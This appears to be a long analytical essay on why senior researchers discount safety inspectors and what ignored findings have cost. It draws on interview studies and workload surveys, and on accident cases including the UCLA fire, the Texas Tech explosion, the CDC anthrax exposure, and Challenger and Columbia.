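A PI who delegates accepts the rule and the finding but leaves the repair to someone else and doesn't follow up. One coordinator described a professor with a prestigious chair as "sort of untouchable". The professor had handed all responsibility for safety to a laboratory manager, who put safety training at the bottom of his list and said it was not going to happen.

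The three responses can overlap, and some are worse than others. Delegation can work well if the person who takes over has the time and authority to do the job. Schröder of UCLA said in *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* that a laboratory supervisor who actively monitors safety can sometimes do as much good as a professor. The problem with the laboratory manager was that nobody above him seemed to mind.

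Another interview comes closer to showing that a coordinator's standing affected the response. After a preliminary inspection, the coordinator, who was not on the faculty, emailed the findings to a PI under his own name. He recalled the reaction as "Who is this guy". Coordinators also said they could get an unresponsive professor to act only with the support of other professors. That fits the case of the PI who ignored the same findings for years until a committee raised them. But a committee brings pressure as well as prestige, so its success doesn't show that prestige alone made the difference.

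All of these stories come from safety staff. The authors did not watch the exchanges or ask the PIs for their side, and the professor who wrote the vicious email might have called it a fair correction. The authors acknowledge that they therefore cannot say how common each response was. They also did more interviews between 2017 and 2019, after finding the pattern in the inspection records, so they already knew what they were trying to explain. The interviews suggest reasons for the pattern but are not a separate test of it, and the authors present their explanations as hypotheses for later work.

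They stress that the persistent offenders were a small part of the faculty and a small fraction of the PIs who received reports of violations. Elsewhere, they write that "a considerable number" of high-status scientists deny that the rules are relevant. Without a count, the two statements are hard to reconcile. The safest reading is probably that most PIs fixed most violations, while a few took up much of the coordinators' time.

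Some of those few may have been overwhelmed more than contemptuous. *Compliance Disengagement in Research*, which introduces a questionnaire on why researchers break rules, reports that the explanations from members of ethics review boards included investigators being overloaded or not knowing the regulations. Both could apply to a PI with many grants and a crowded laboratory. The article also cites an analysis of 40 research misconduct cases in which self-centred thinking was the most common feature, appearing in 48%. That is closer to the coordinators' description, but research misconduct, such as fabricating data, is far more serious than leaving a box in a corridor.

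One department head at the university repeatedly failed to take the yearly online safety training. His coordinator made an appointment and sat with him for two hours to go through the course. The scientist commented on the procedures as they went, learned some things about chemical waste, and suggested better ways of handling biological waste. Basbug and colleagues see his behaviour as a sign of entitlement, and it may have been, but he evidently had useful things to say about the rules when someone was there to listen.

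### Evidence from elsewhere

Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis of funding and violations at another university. The closest support comes from *Risk Perceptions and Safety Cultures in the Handling of Nanomaterials*, an interview study of universities and companies. Academic interviewees often thought that younger staff worked more safely than older staff, and that technicians worked more safely than researchers. These are impressions, and older researchers are not necessarily more successful. The interviewees also blamed poor compliance on managers' lack of attention to safety and on poor access to protective equipment, neither of which depends on the worker's rank.

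*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, a large Dutch survey on research integrity, found instead that PhD candidates and junior researchers were more likely than their seniors to report frequently engaging in at least one questionable practice. They had the highest rates for eight of the eleven practices. The authors suggest that inexperience and poor supervision may be partly to blame, which would make the seniors partly responsible. The survey relied on self-reports about research conduct, not laboratory safety, but it gives reason to doubt that rule-breaking in general rises with rank.

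Zhang and Wei (2023) pooled 132 samples from 95 articles and found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status behaved more ethically. This loosely fits the inspection records, where more funding was associated with more violations but tenure, at equal funding, was not. The fit is only loose because tenure is a kind of power as well as a mark of status, since it protects a professor from dismissal. Basbug and colleagues also regard any breach of safety rules as unethical because it can endanger other people, but an untidy bench is a very mild example.

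Silbey believes the pattern extends well beyond universities. In an interview for the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Clash of Professional Autonomy and Regulatory Compliance*, she argued that most large organisations contain people whom rules barely affect, such as executives, surgeons, financial analysts and employees with valuable clients. She said people in the middle ranks, who have some expertise and often deal with regulators, are most likely to make rules work in practice. The interview includes no figures for these occupations. Basbug and colleagues are more cautious. They studied one university in the early years of its safety system, and they note that industrial and private research firms could be different.

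## Why do researchers discount the people who inspect them, and when are they right to?

Researchers are sometimes right to dismiss safety findings, because some rules suit a factory better than a laboratory and some inspectors know little about the work they inspect. But professors also dismiss inspectors they have hardly met, and experienced truck drivers do much the same.

### Threat, ally or obstacle

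Gray and Silbey compared how people in trucking, manufacturing and science talked about regulators. They drew on interviews with 158 truck drivers and 281 people at universities, and on the five months Gray spent as a production worker in a Canadian factory that made steel and car parts. They asked people how they did their work and what frustrated them, rarely asking about regulation directly, and then collected every mention of an inspector or a rule. At the universities, "regulators" included the safety staff as well as government inspectors.

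People who saw the regulator as a threat feared punishment and tried to look compliant. On the morning of a factory tour, Gray arrived to find clean floors and safety guards on every machine. By the next day the guards were off and there was oil on the floor again. One worker had signed forms saying he had received safety training when he had not, because he didn't want to be responsible for 450 people losing their jobs. University researchers also rushed to clean up before inspections, and sometimes poured incompatible waste into one container, which produced noxious fumes or a small explosion.

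An ally knows the work and helps find a way to comply. Eastern's EHS managers came to see the EPA's lawyers as allies after meeting them regularly, and the two sides swapped stories about their most stubborn colleagues. Eastern's own attorney, who rarely spoke to the EPA outside the formal reports, kept treating the same lawyers as the enemy.

An obstacle is someone who gets in the way of the work without understanding it well enough to make it safer. Gray and Silbey rated each group's expertise, autonomy and contact with regulators, and set the ratings beside the group's usual view:

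| Group | Expertise | Autonomy | Contact with regulators | Usual view of the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory production workers | Low | Low | Low | Threat |
| Skilled factory workers | High | Low to medium | Low | Threat |
| Company truck drivers | High | Medium | Medium | Threat or obstacle |
| Drivers who own their truck | High | High | Medium | Threat or obstacle |
| Graduate students | Low to medium | Low to medium | Low | Any of the three |
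| Professors | High | High | Low | Obstacle |
| University EHS officers | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Ally |

Skilled factory workers and professors both had high expertise and little contact with regulators, but the factory workers saw them as a threat and the professors saw them as an obstacle. The groups differed because professors had more autonomy. A supervisor could make a factory worker's life miserable, while a professor had little to fear and could be scornful.

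Gray and Silbey also associate the "obstacle" view with rare contact, but their own ratings support this less well. Truck drivers met inspectors moderately often, and many still saw them as an obstacle. The EHS officers met inspectors frequently and saw them as allies, but their own job was to enforce the same rules, so they might have felt that way however often they met.

Experienced truck drivers complained, as the professors did, that inspectors had no idea what the job involved. Drivers don't have academic freedom or doctorates, so it is harder to blame the culture of science for this complaint. The cause is probably something the two groups share, such as skill and working without close supervision. The evidence is suggestive at best. The study's categories were devised after the interviews were collected, and the study did not measure whether people who saw an obstacle complied less.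 It presents that link as a hypothesis.

### Status, attention and incentives

Perhaps the simplest explanation for a professor's scorn is wounded pride. A scientist who has spent decades building a reputation may take a correction as an affront when it comes from an administrator, but as advice when it comes from an eminent colleague. If so, discounting should increase with the difference in rank and disappear when a peer makes the correction. That fits the safety coordinators' stories of professors who acted only when other professors stepped in.

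In a story from Gray and Silbey, a professor seems to have clashed with safety staff mainly because he didn't want to lose his office, though an observer could easily have blamed his pride. He pried up a cracked tile in the office, discovered asbestos and called the EHS office. Something went wrong when the staff arrived, and he threw them out. They decided to seal the room and keep him out for a week. An administrator settled the matter by sending the facilities department instead, whose workers sealed the floor the same afternoon and repaired it the next day. He held meetings there in between. If rank had been the problem, he should have objected to the facilities department's carpenters and painters too.

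A researcher's status can also affect how staff enforce the rules. Gray and Silbey found that when a "star" professor's laboratory failed an inspection, university staff often fixed the problems themselves instead of insisting that the professor do it. A star who ignores findings may therefore have learned that someone else will deal with them.

Researchers also worry about their standing with one another. Evans and Silbey (2021), in *Co-Opting Regulation*, describe a laboratory whose members often cleaned up spills without calling the safety staff. A call could close the laboratory temporarily, interrupting everyone's work and making the person who had caused the spill look incompetent. They avoided the safety staff because they were afraid of looking foolish, not because they looked down on them.

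Ana Guinote, a social psychologist at University College London, has proposed that power lets people concentrate on their own goals. People without power have to watch for what those above them might want, while people with power can ignore most things unrelated to their task. In the experiments she reported in *Power and Goal Pursuit* (2007), participants who felt powerful chose a course of action sooner and persisted longer than those who felt powerless. A professor whose attention worked this way would overlook an email about a blocked corridor, whoever sent it, but would quickly notice a warning that bacteria were ruining the cell cultures.

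Experiments on power often ask students to remember a time when they had it, or give them a powerful role for a few minutes. Neither is much like running a laboratory for twenty years. Earlier research had also suggested that people who had just recalled having power were worse at taking another person's perspective, but Ebersole and colleagues tried to replicate this with students from 20 participant pools in *Many Labs 3* (2016) and found no such effect. This doesn't refute Guinote's claim, which is about goals, but it is a reason to be cautious about experiments that create power so briefly.

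Incentives could produce the same neglect without changing how people think. Scientists advance by publishing papers and winning grants, not by passing inspections. If this is the main cause, the rank of the person raising a concern should matter little, and an ambitious student should cut corners as readily as a professor.

The truck drivers provide the clearest evidence. One from Missouri said that top management talked about safety constantly but rewarded dispatchers for on-time delivery. Another from Connecticut said it was impossible to keep the logbook legally and make the appointments. Company drivers reported more pressure than those who owned their trucks, because an owner could refuse a load. At the factory, a former team leader said that a summer student who complained about safety would get a worse job and might not be hired again.

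Gray and Silbey saw safety come second to profit in the factory and on the road, and to producing knowledge in the laboratory. But incentives can't be the whole explanation for why researchers discount safety staff. Chemists and biologists at Eastern needed papers and grants equally, yet the chemists despised the safety staff and the biologists asked them for help.

The finding that better-funded laboratories had slightly more violations doesn't favor any of these explanations over the others, because a PI with a large grant probably has more prestige, more power and more work to finish.

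### Rules that don't fit the work

These explanations don't address whether the researcher is right, and sometimes the researcher has a strong case. One chemist complained to Gray and Silbey about the federal rule that every waste jar must have a cap. The chemist asked how tight the cap should be, since some acids will burst a tightly capped container, and whether the laboratory would be in violation if 72 of 75 jars had caps. These are reasonable questions, and a graduate student filling in an inspection form could hardly be expected to answer them.

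Scientists told Gray and Silbey that safety regulations made sense for industrial plants, where people repeat the same operations, but not for laboratories, where a researcher may do something once with a tiny quantity. A chemist added that existing laws were not relevant to some of the laboratory's substances, which were so new that nobody knew their hazards.

Rules can also contradict each other. A senior scientist in the laboratory that Evans and Silbey studied pointed out that researchers should wear gloves to carry cells but must not wear them in shared spaces such as the lift. Should he carry cells to a machine on another floor with one gloved hand and press the lift button with the other, bare hand? The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) describes two federal bodies that regulate animal research and whose requirements can conflict. Some studies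 fall under both.

The truck drivers thought one rule made them less safe. To prevent exhaustion, American regulations allowed them to drive only within a 14-hour window, followed by ten hours off. The clock kept running while they sat in traffic or waited for someone to unload the truck. A driver from Texas ran out of hours at a dock in Philadelphia and spent the night there listening to sirens and gunshots, too frightened to sleep. Another, with 33 years' experience, said he got drowsy in the afternoon but had to keep driving because stopping would use up his hours.

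Some inspectors also lack the knowledge they need. After the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, members of a national commission asked federal inspectors how wells are cemented. According to a commissioner whom Gray and Silbey quote, the inspectors freely admitted that they didn't know and had to trust the companies. A rig engineer would have had good reason to doubt these inspectors' technical advice. But their ignorance also made them too lenient, which was a reason to improve inspection rather than reduce it.

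The scientists' arguments have a similar weakness. If nobody knows what a new compound does to the body, a careful chemist should take more precautions with it, and a generic rule about gloves and fume hoods may be the best guide available. Gray and Silbey also doubt that industrial work is as routine as the scientists supposed.

More damagingly, scientists often called regulators incompetent after little or no face-to-face contact with them. They had picked up the idea from the news, colleagues' stories and students' complaints. Senior scientists also tended to call the safety staff only after an accident. The chemist with the acid jars had a good question, but the safety office may have had an answer.

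### Time lost to paperwork

Researchers also object to the total amount of administration, even when each requirement is sensible. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, which brings together American universities and federal agencies to reduce red tape, has surveyed scientists about this three times. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports that in the most recent survey, in 2018, researchers estimated that administrative requirements took 44.3% of their research time, or about 12 hours a week, up from 42.3% in the two earlier surveys. The burden was heavier for people who worked with animals or human subjects, and for those with several grants or more than $500,000 a year in direct costs.

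It would be a mistake to blame safety officers for most of this. Schneider, Ness and colleagues (2014), in *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*, break down the earlier figure using answers from 13,453 PIs:

| Activity | Share of time for federally funded research |
|---|---|
| Active research | 57.7% |
| Writing proposals | 15.4% |
| Administration after an award | 13.6% |
| Writing reports | 7.6% |
| Administration before an award | 5.7% |

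Proposals and reports took 23% of research time. All other administration, including budgets and hiring as well as safety and ethics, took 19.3%. The 6% of PIs who faced few other requirements still lost 31% of their time, while the quarter who dealt with several demanding areas, such as human subjects and laboratory safety together, lost 46%. The difference suggests that the additional rules took up about 15 percentage points of the most heavily regulated scientists' time.

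These estimates come from the 26% of PIs who answered, and people who resent paperwork may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have found it hard to separate administrative requirements from research, since writing a proposal can force a scientist to think through an experiment. Licitra, in *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*, repeats the popular version of the statistic, that academics spend over 40% of their federally funded research time on "administrative and regulatory matters". A reader could easily take this to mean that scientists spend two days a week on safety forms.

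The PIs thought that more administrative help could reduce the lost time from 42% to about 31%, giving them back roughly four hours a week. This suggests that they objected partly to doing the paperwork themselves. A university could meet that objection by hiring more support staff, without relaxing any rules.

The number of rules is growing. According to the National Academies, 62% of the federal research regulations and policies adopted or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024. The last workload survey predates much of this growth, so the burden may now be heavier. Many universities add to it because they are so afraid of breaking a rule that they choose the strictest interpretation, even when a more lenient one would be legal.

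Safety staff should also take seriously the National Academies' argument that treating trivial and serious hazards alike takes researchers' time away from the serious ones. An officer who cites a laboratory for a box in a corridor and a leaking solvent bottle in the same email, with equal emphasis, makes both findings easier to ignore.

### Ethics review

Social scientists have made a more fundamental complaint about the boards that review research on people. In *Ethics Creep* (2004), Kevin Haggerty, a Canadian sociologist who had served on such a board, argued that ethics review was spreading to new activities and tightening its regulation of those it already covered. He thought boards speculated about unlikely harms and came to equate following their procedures with behaving ethically, even though a researcher could break a rule without wronging anyone or treat people badly while following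 every rule.

The workload survey partly supports his complaint. Ethics board requirements were among the most time-consuming that PIs faced on projects with human subjects. Schneider and colleagues report that more than 800 of the roughly 6,000 comments about frustrations concerned this kind of review, though only 44% of respondents worked with human subjects. But a tiresome requirement can still be worthwhile, and the survey did not measure how many people the boards protected.

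Adam Hedgecoe, who had watched ethics committees at work in Britain's health service, argued against the critics in *Research Ethics Review and the Sociological Research Relationship* (2008) that the committees were not inherently hostile to social research. Defenders of review also point out that researchers have a personal interest in their studies going ahead, while participants may be unable to judge the risks. The National Academies criticize the bureaucracy but consider careful oversight necessary for participants' safety.

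Haggerty's argument is most persuasive for low-risk work, such as interviewing officials about their jobs. It is much weaker for a drug trial, where a mistake could kill someone and the investigator may badly want the drug to succeed. Neither side's argument depends on the reviewer's rank. Some sociologists object to consent forms they think are pointless even when the board is made up entirely of sociologists.

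### What one laboratory did with its rules

Evans spent 17 months, usually two or three days a week, watching a laboratory of 41 people who studied blood diseases and cancer. The researchers recognised four kinds of hazard: harm to their bodies, harm to the environment, ruined experiments and lost trust between colleagues. The regulations addressed only the first two. Evans and Silbey found that the researchers followed a rule strictly when it dealt with something that posed all four hazards.

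One such threat was a virus that the laboratory had engineered to infect human cells. Nobody knew what it would do to a person, and one student called it the scariest material they handled. Before using it, a researcher had to put a sign on the door and announce the work aloud, repeating the announcement if colleagues did not nod. Nobody could start without speaking to one of the two senior members who controlled access to the virus workstation. The laboratory had made this last rule itself, and people treated it as seriously as the law.

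Members also developed their own methods where the regulations gave no detailed instructions. One technician had to add phenol, which gives off toxic vapour, to dozens of tubes. She learned to open and close each tube with two fingers while pipetting with her other hand. She did the first step under the only chemical fume hood and later steps at her bench. The hood was awkward and sometimes dangerous to use because the laboratory also stored its hazardous waste there. Her skill reduced the exposure, although a safety officer might reasonably have asked for a second hood.

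The senior scientist went further with hydrofluoric acid, which can kill on contact with skin. One researcher had brought some in and shown everyone a first-aid kit at a meeting. Without being told to by an inspector, the senior scientist concluded that members should stop bringing it in, because the group had grown too large for him to know what people three benches away were doing. Scientists who take precautions like these without an inspector present can hardly be reckless in general. Their behaviour fits the idea that people attend to whatever threatens their own goals.

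Experienced researchers wore lab coats only for work they considered especially dangerous, so people nearby took a coat as a warning to keep away. They also thought that wearing one all the time marked a person as a novice. A new doctoral student, called Alice in the study, thought most scientists would find the recommended protection excessive for 90% of chemicals. She couldn't yet tell which chemicals made up the other 10%, so she usually wore her coat.

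The senior scientist supported this caution and sent newcomers who weren't wearing lab coats to get them. Others mocked it with the standing joke that "Laboratory coats are for when you are cold". The laboratory's system depended on people knowing when they needed protection, but the jokes pushed beginners to give up protection before they had learned when they needed it.

Inspectors also used their judgement about some clear violations. The regulations banned pipetting by mouth, in which a person sucks liquid up a tube and risks swallowing it. Inspectors didn't usually enforce the ban, so lab members didn't bother to hide their mouth pipettes before an inspection.

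Evans and Silbey believe that mixing regulations with expert judgement made the laboratory's safety practices more resilient. They may be right, but they did not compare the laboratory's injuries with those of a stricter one. Their explanation also fits their data suspiciously well. Members strictly followed all 15 practices that Evans and Silbey linked to all four hazards, and none of the other 18. Evans and Silbey identified the hazards from the same observations they used to judge compliance, so they may have been more inclined to see all four hazards where people were being careful.

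### Telling a good objection from a snub

Experience in laboratories suggests that it is useful to ask what a PI has done about the hazard, as well as whether the PI would accept what the inspector said if an admired colleague had said it. Someone with a real technical objection should be able to name the danger, explain why the rule doesn't reduce it and point to something that does.

Sam, a researcher in the laboratory, passes easily. He called the second, disposable coat required for virus work a joke. He complained that people put on the extra coat and then carried tubes of virus across the room to a shared centrifuge, where they could leak. He thought proper bleaching mattered more. An officer might still insist on the coat, but should also address the risk of leaks at the centrifuge.

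The people with the mouth pipettes were not justified in ignoring the ban, since there is no record of them arguing that it was mistaken or offering a safer way to do the same thing. But they were not discounting anyone because of rank. They expected no penalty, and would probably have left the pipettes out whoever had written the rule.

The chemist with the acid jars could reject advice on its merits or because of who gave it. Suppose the safety office told him to use a cap that lets gas escape. If he explained why that would not work for his acids, he would be disagreeing on the merits. If he ignored the advice but adopted it when another chemist suggested it, he would have been discounting it because it came from a safety officer.

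A safety committee could try this deliberately. When a PI disputes a finding, the committee could ask for the objection in writing, remove the names of the PI and the officer, and send the exchange to a scientist elsewhere who works with the same hazard. If the outside scientist sided with the PI, the office should change its advice. The procedure would not work for a PI who never replies to the officer's email, because the committee would have no objection to send.

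## What has it cost when researchers set safety findings aside?

In October 2008, a safety officer reported that members of a UCLA chemistry laboratory were not wearing lab coats. Two months later, a fire there fatally burned Sheharbano Sangji, who was not wearing one. Hers is the best-documented case of a serious accident after a laboratory left a safety finding uncorrected, but an ordinary cotton lab coat might not have saved her. In other accidents in chemistry, biology and engineering, oversight was plainly weak, but it is often unclear whether the people responsible for it had found the hazard that caused the accident.

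### The fire at UCLA

Patrick Harran joined UCLA in July 2008 as a tenured professor, with an endowed chair and $3.2 million to set up his laboratory. He hired Sangji in October. She had graduated in May and then worked briefly for a chemical company, which never let her work in the laboratory without a more experienced chemist present.

Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, investigated her death, and its investigator traced what happened to the finding in *University of California Los Angeles, Investigation Report* (Baudendistel, 2009). Michael Wheatley, the chemical safety officer, inspected Harran's laboratory on 30 October. He had begun inspecting UCLA's laboratories that month, and his inspections in a previous job had focused on biohazards. None of the three people he saw, including the graduate student showing him around, wore a lab coat. He wrote in his report that people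 were not wearing coats, gloves or eye protection, and that they must. He sent it to Harran, with copies to his own manager and the chair of the chemistry department.

A PI customarily had 30 days to correct a violation. Harran asked for an extension until his group moved to its permanent space upstairs, and Wheatley agreed. The graduate student later testified that he and a colleague had corrected most of the items on the report. But most of the group still did not wear lab coats regularly.

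On 29 December, in the same temporary laboratory, Sangji was drawing tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air, into a plastic syringe. The plunger came out, and the liquid spilled onto her hands and synthetic sweatshirt and caught fire. She died 18 days later.

Harran partly disputed the finding. He told Baudendistel he had suspected that Wheatley meant people in the student rooms, but he never asked him. He also said that no university policy required lab coats, and he had some support. The graduate student testified that Wheatley had told him coats were at the researcher's discretion. Wheatley didn't remember saying so, but he agreed that the university only recommended them. The laboratory had therefore received a firm written instruction and, by the student's account, a much weaker one in person.

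Officials in the safety office also disagreed about its powers. Its director, James Gibson, said inspectors could shut a laboratory if they saw something serious, although he couldn't recall a case of this. William Peck, who managed the inspectors, said the office had no enforcement authority and its findings were basically recommendations. If a PI didn't correct a problem, the inspector issued another report.

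It is unclear whether acting on the finding would have saved Sangji. Baudendistel judged a cotton coat "wholly insufficient" for Sangji's work. A colleague tried to smother the flames with his lab coat, and it caught fire too. A scientist at the company that supplied the chemical said a fire-resistant coat was the bare minimum.

The way she transferred the liquid was also dangerous. She was drawing about 53 millilitres into a 60-millilitre syringe, although chemists usually use one that holds twice the amount being transferred. Her needle was about two inches long, but the supplier recommended one to two feet. She had done the reaction only once before, at a third of the scale. Wheatley's inspection would not have caught any of this, because he had never reviewed a laboratory's written procedures, and Harran's group had none of its own for this chemical.

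Telling everyone to put on a cotton coat would probably not have prevented the fire, though it might have made the burns less severe. Harran could well have prevented the fire if the safety report had prompted him to check what people were handling, how they had learned to do it and what they wore. The state's report said Sheri Sangji's death could have been prevented, according to the Daily Bruin's *Professor, UCLA at fault for staff member Sheri Sangji's death* (2012).

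### The legal outcome

Cal/OSHA issued four citations to the university and fined it $31,875. One citation, for failing to correct unsafe conditions promptly, referred to the October inspection. The university had documented the problem itself, which made it harder to argue that nobody knew about it.

Baudendistel's report listed involuntary manslaughter among the possible charges. In December 2011, prosecutors instead charged Harran and the Regents, the university's governing body, with felony violations of the state's labour code. Basbug and colleagues describe an indictment on four felony counts, but the *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement* from the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office records a complaint, with three counts against the Regents.

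Under that agreement, reached in July 2012, prosecutors dropped the charges against the Regents. In return, the university accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, committed to a safety programme and promised a $500,000 law scholarship in Sangji's name. Prosecutors agreed partly because a conviction could harm the other campuses, for example through the loss of research funding.

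In 2014 Harran reached a separate agreement that suspended his prosecution while he met conditions including community service and a $10,000 payment to a burn centre. A court later dismissed the charges against him. Neither he nor the university was convicted, although Basbug and colleagues call the case criminal negligence.

Harran did suffer a professional penalty. In 2015, the American Association for the Advancement of Science announced his nomination as a fellow, then decided not to proceed after Sangji's family objected.

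### The explosion at Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers in an explosion that also burned his hands and face and injured one of his eyes. He was working on a project, funded by the Department of Homeland Security, to make and study potentially explosive compounds so that others could learn to detect them. He and a first-year student had decided to make a batch large enough for all their tests, according to *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, a case study by the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

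They made about 10 grams of the compound, though the two PIs had set a limit of 100 milligrams. The PIs had given that limit only by word of mouth, and none of the students interviewed knew it was strict. The injured student wore goggles while he broke up clumps in the compound, then took them off and walked away. He came back to stir it once more without putting the goggles back on, and it detonated.

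The university's safety inspector and the department's safety adviser had often found violations in its 118 laboratories. They reported these to the PI and the department chair, but often neither acted. Some PIs thought notifying the chair amounted to "building a case" against them. Some also considered the recommended changes outside their control because they could not "babysit" their students. The chair had a potential conflict of interest because he or she was both responsible for the department's safety and a PI.

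The safety office had no effective way around the chair. It belonged to the facilities office, and its director answered to the vice president in charge of administration and finance. The provost and the vice president for research had influence over professors, but the safety office neither had to send them its findings nor was expected to. It could not close a laboratory and saw itself as a consultant. (After the explosion, the university moved it under the vice president for research.)

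Correcting the recorded violations probably would not have prevented the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board describes them as general laboratory safety violations and does not report that any inspector had warned about the explosives work. The university's chemical safety plan followed a federal standard that mainly covered toxic exposure, so it did not require written procedures for explosives. The general safety training that the student had missed probably would not have stopped him from making too much of the explosive. A strictly enforced goggles rule might have protected his eye but not his fingers.

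A better chance had come roughly three years earlier, when a student in the same research groups confused two units of measurement and made 30 grams of an explosive. The PI heard about it at a group meeting and immediately split the material into smaller, safer quantities. The student who was later injured saw this, but nobody reported the incident outside the groups. The Board thought that written procedures on the danger of larger batches might have made the 2010 accident less likely.

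This PI did not dismiss the danger, but the research groups dealt with it privately, so the university had no chance to learn from it. If the safety office had heard about the 30 grams, it might have asked what stopped students from doing the same thing deliberately.

### Live anthrax at the CDC

In June 2014, scientists in a high-containment laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) treated anthrax bacteria to kill them and sent samples to laboratories with fewer precautions. They then discovered that some of the bacteria might have survived. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, though none became ill.

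The CDC's own report, published that July, emphasized above all that nobody senior had reviewed and approved a written plan for the work. The scientists had used a method that had not been shown to kill anthrax spores reliably, and they had chosen a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked. A competent reviewer could have raised both problems before the work began, so a review would probably have prevented the exposure.

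But that account describes no ignored warning. It shows what can happen when oversight is absent, and gives little evidence of whether the scientists would have listened to a biosafety officer.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built its booster rockets, had recommended against launching because they feared the cold would stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. NASA officials challenged the recommendation during a teleconference, and Thiokol's managers reversed it.

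The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference before the launch. Its 1986 report titled the chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program". At the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. Waiting for warmer weather would probably have saved the crew, although the booster joint's faulty design would still have endangered later flights.

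Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, also killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit to check for damage, but managers did not pursue them. This time, safety staff were in the meetings, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its 2003 report that they had gone along with the analysis when they should have questioned it independently. Their organisation also depended on the shuttle programme for its resources.

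The board considered a rescue by another shuttle difficult but feasible, if managers had recognised the damage early enough. Without images, nobody had a reason to attempt a rescue, though images alone would not have saved the crew.

In NASA's failures, unlike UCLA's, the warnings that did not change the decision came from engineers who knew the hardware. Their managers had schedules to keep and the power to decide. Technical expertise did not guarantee the engineers a hearing, so we can't assume that safety staff lose arguments only because they know less science.

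### Costs without an accident

The most obvious result of ignoring a safety finding is that the hazard remains, and some of the damage builds up over years. In November 2007, a UCLA graduate student named Matthew Graf spilled ethanol near a burner and set his shirt on fire. He was not wearing a lab coat, and he spent about a week in hospital. When Baudendistel went to interview him nearly two years later, Graf was working at a laboratory bench, again without a coat.

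Inspectors may also stop pressing for changes. In 2000, Peck reviewed his office's inspection reports and found that missing protective equipment was among the most common violations. He published the results in a newsletter for the chemistry department. When he repeated the review about four years later, he found the same problems. He told his inspectors to keep checking for them, but the office did not increase inspections or do anything else. Peck said it was hard to convince the professors, and "if the professors didn't enforce it, nobody did".

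Peck's staff gave up, but the office had about 20 inspectors for roughly 2,000 laboratories, and it usually responded to an ignored report by writing another. If inspectors stop insisting, a professor can reasonably conclude that the matter was never important. Harran could make a similar argument when he said that coats were not required.

News of accidents also failed to reach safety officials. Graf's PI dismissed Graf's accident as very minor, according to Peck. The university did not report it to the state, which later fined the university $23,900, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*. Gibson, who had become director of the safety office two months before Graf's accident, said he learned of it only after Sangji's.

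A week before Sangji's fire, another UCLA chemist, Jonah Chung, was working without a coat or proper eye protection when a reaction exploded in his face. Wheatley investigated the accident. A week was little time to change a whole department's habits, but the university had already had more than a year to learn from Graf's case.

The National Research Council notes that students depend on their PI for money and education, and that this difference in power can keep them from reporting hazards and near misses. A student who sees the PI dismiss an inspector's report may also expect the PI to dismiss a student's complaint. This last point is an inference, but it would help explain why a safety office hears so little from the people closest to the danger.

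Paperwork can make a laboratory look safer than it is. Before Harran started at UCLA, he signed a form certifying that he had received the employee safety handbook and read his responsibilities. He told Baudendistel that he did not recall getting the handbook, and that the form was one of many he had to sign to complete his appointment.

After the fire, Harran gave the safety office the supplier's technical bulletin as his laboratory's procedure for handling tert-butyllithium. He later said the group followed it only in a general way. Paul Hurley, the senior researcher Harran had relied on to train Sangji, may never have read it, since he said he took the bulletins out of the packaging and put them aside. An auditor who checked only for a signed form and a written procedure could have passed the laboratory.

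The National Research Council similarly criticizes rules that set minimum standards, because the minimum can become the target. It recommends that universities also track information that might help prevent accidents, such as near misses and whether research groups discuss safety. Research groups at Texas Tech held weekly meetings, but mainly discussed experimental results.

### Is this just hindsight?

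Laboratories ignore so many safety warnings that an investigator who works backwards from an injury will often find one. University inspectors had already faulted other laboratories in Sangji's building for missing or inadequate safety gear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New details emerge in fatal UCLA lab fire*. Wheatley estimated that about 20% of the people in a laboratory would not be wearing coats when he visited. Someone reading his report on Harran's group in November 2008 would have had little reason to single it out.

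This is a strong reason not to treat the missing coats as a prediction of Sangji's death, but it is less convincing as a defence of UCLA's general practice. Graf's burns had already shown what could happen, and the label on the bottle of tert-butyllithium warned that it was spontaneously flammable in air. Peck said everyone knew it was dangerous.

The safety office had no good way to connect these facts. Its inspectors noted whether people wore lab coats, but PIs did not have to tell them what experiments were under way. A missing coat matters far more near a liquid that catches fire in air than near table salt. An inspector who knew which laboratories used such liquids could have treated a missing coat more seriously there, without needing hindsight.

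Accident reports also omit the cases where compliance worked, because when a PI corrects a fault and prevents an accident, there is nothing to investigate. They therefore cannot show how often listening to safety staff prevents harm, or how often ignoring them is harmless.

Most recorded violations are minor, as the EPA's inspection of Eastern University showed, and nobody seems to have measured how many ignored findings lead to harm. By 2011, the Chemical Safety Board had gathered preliminary information on 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001, but there was still no national system for reporting them. To learn how often ignored findings lead to harm, a university would need to track all its findings, record when each was corrected, and compare later injuries in laboratories with similar hazards, because even a complete list of accidents would not be enough.

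An invented figure shows why PIs and safety staff might see the risk so differently. Suppose that one in 10,000 uncorrected reports of missing lab coats leads to a serious burn. A PI who ignored one report a year throughout a career would almost certainly never see anyone hurt, and might decide that the safety office was fussing. But a university with 2,000 laboratories, each ignoring one such report a year, could expect a serious burn about every five years. Whether preventing it would justify 2,000 corrections a year depends on how much time and money they take. Persuading people to put on a coat takes little of either, but clearing every crowded corridor might take a lot.

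## Do researchers listen more to safety staff who work beside them?

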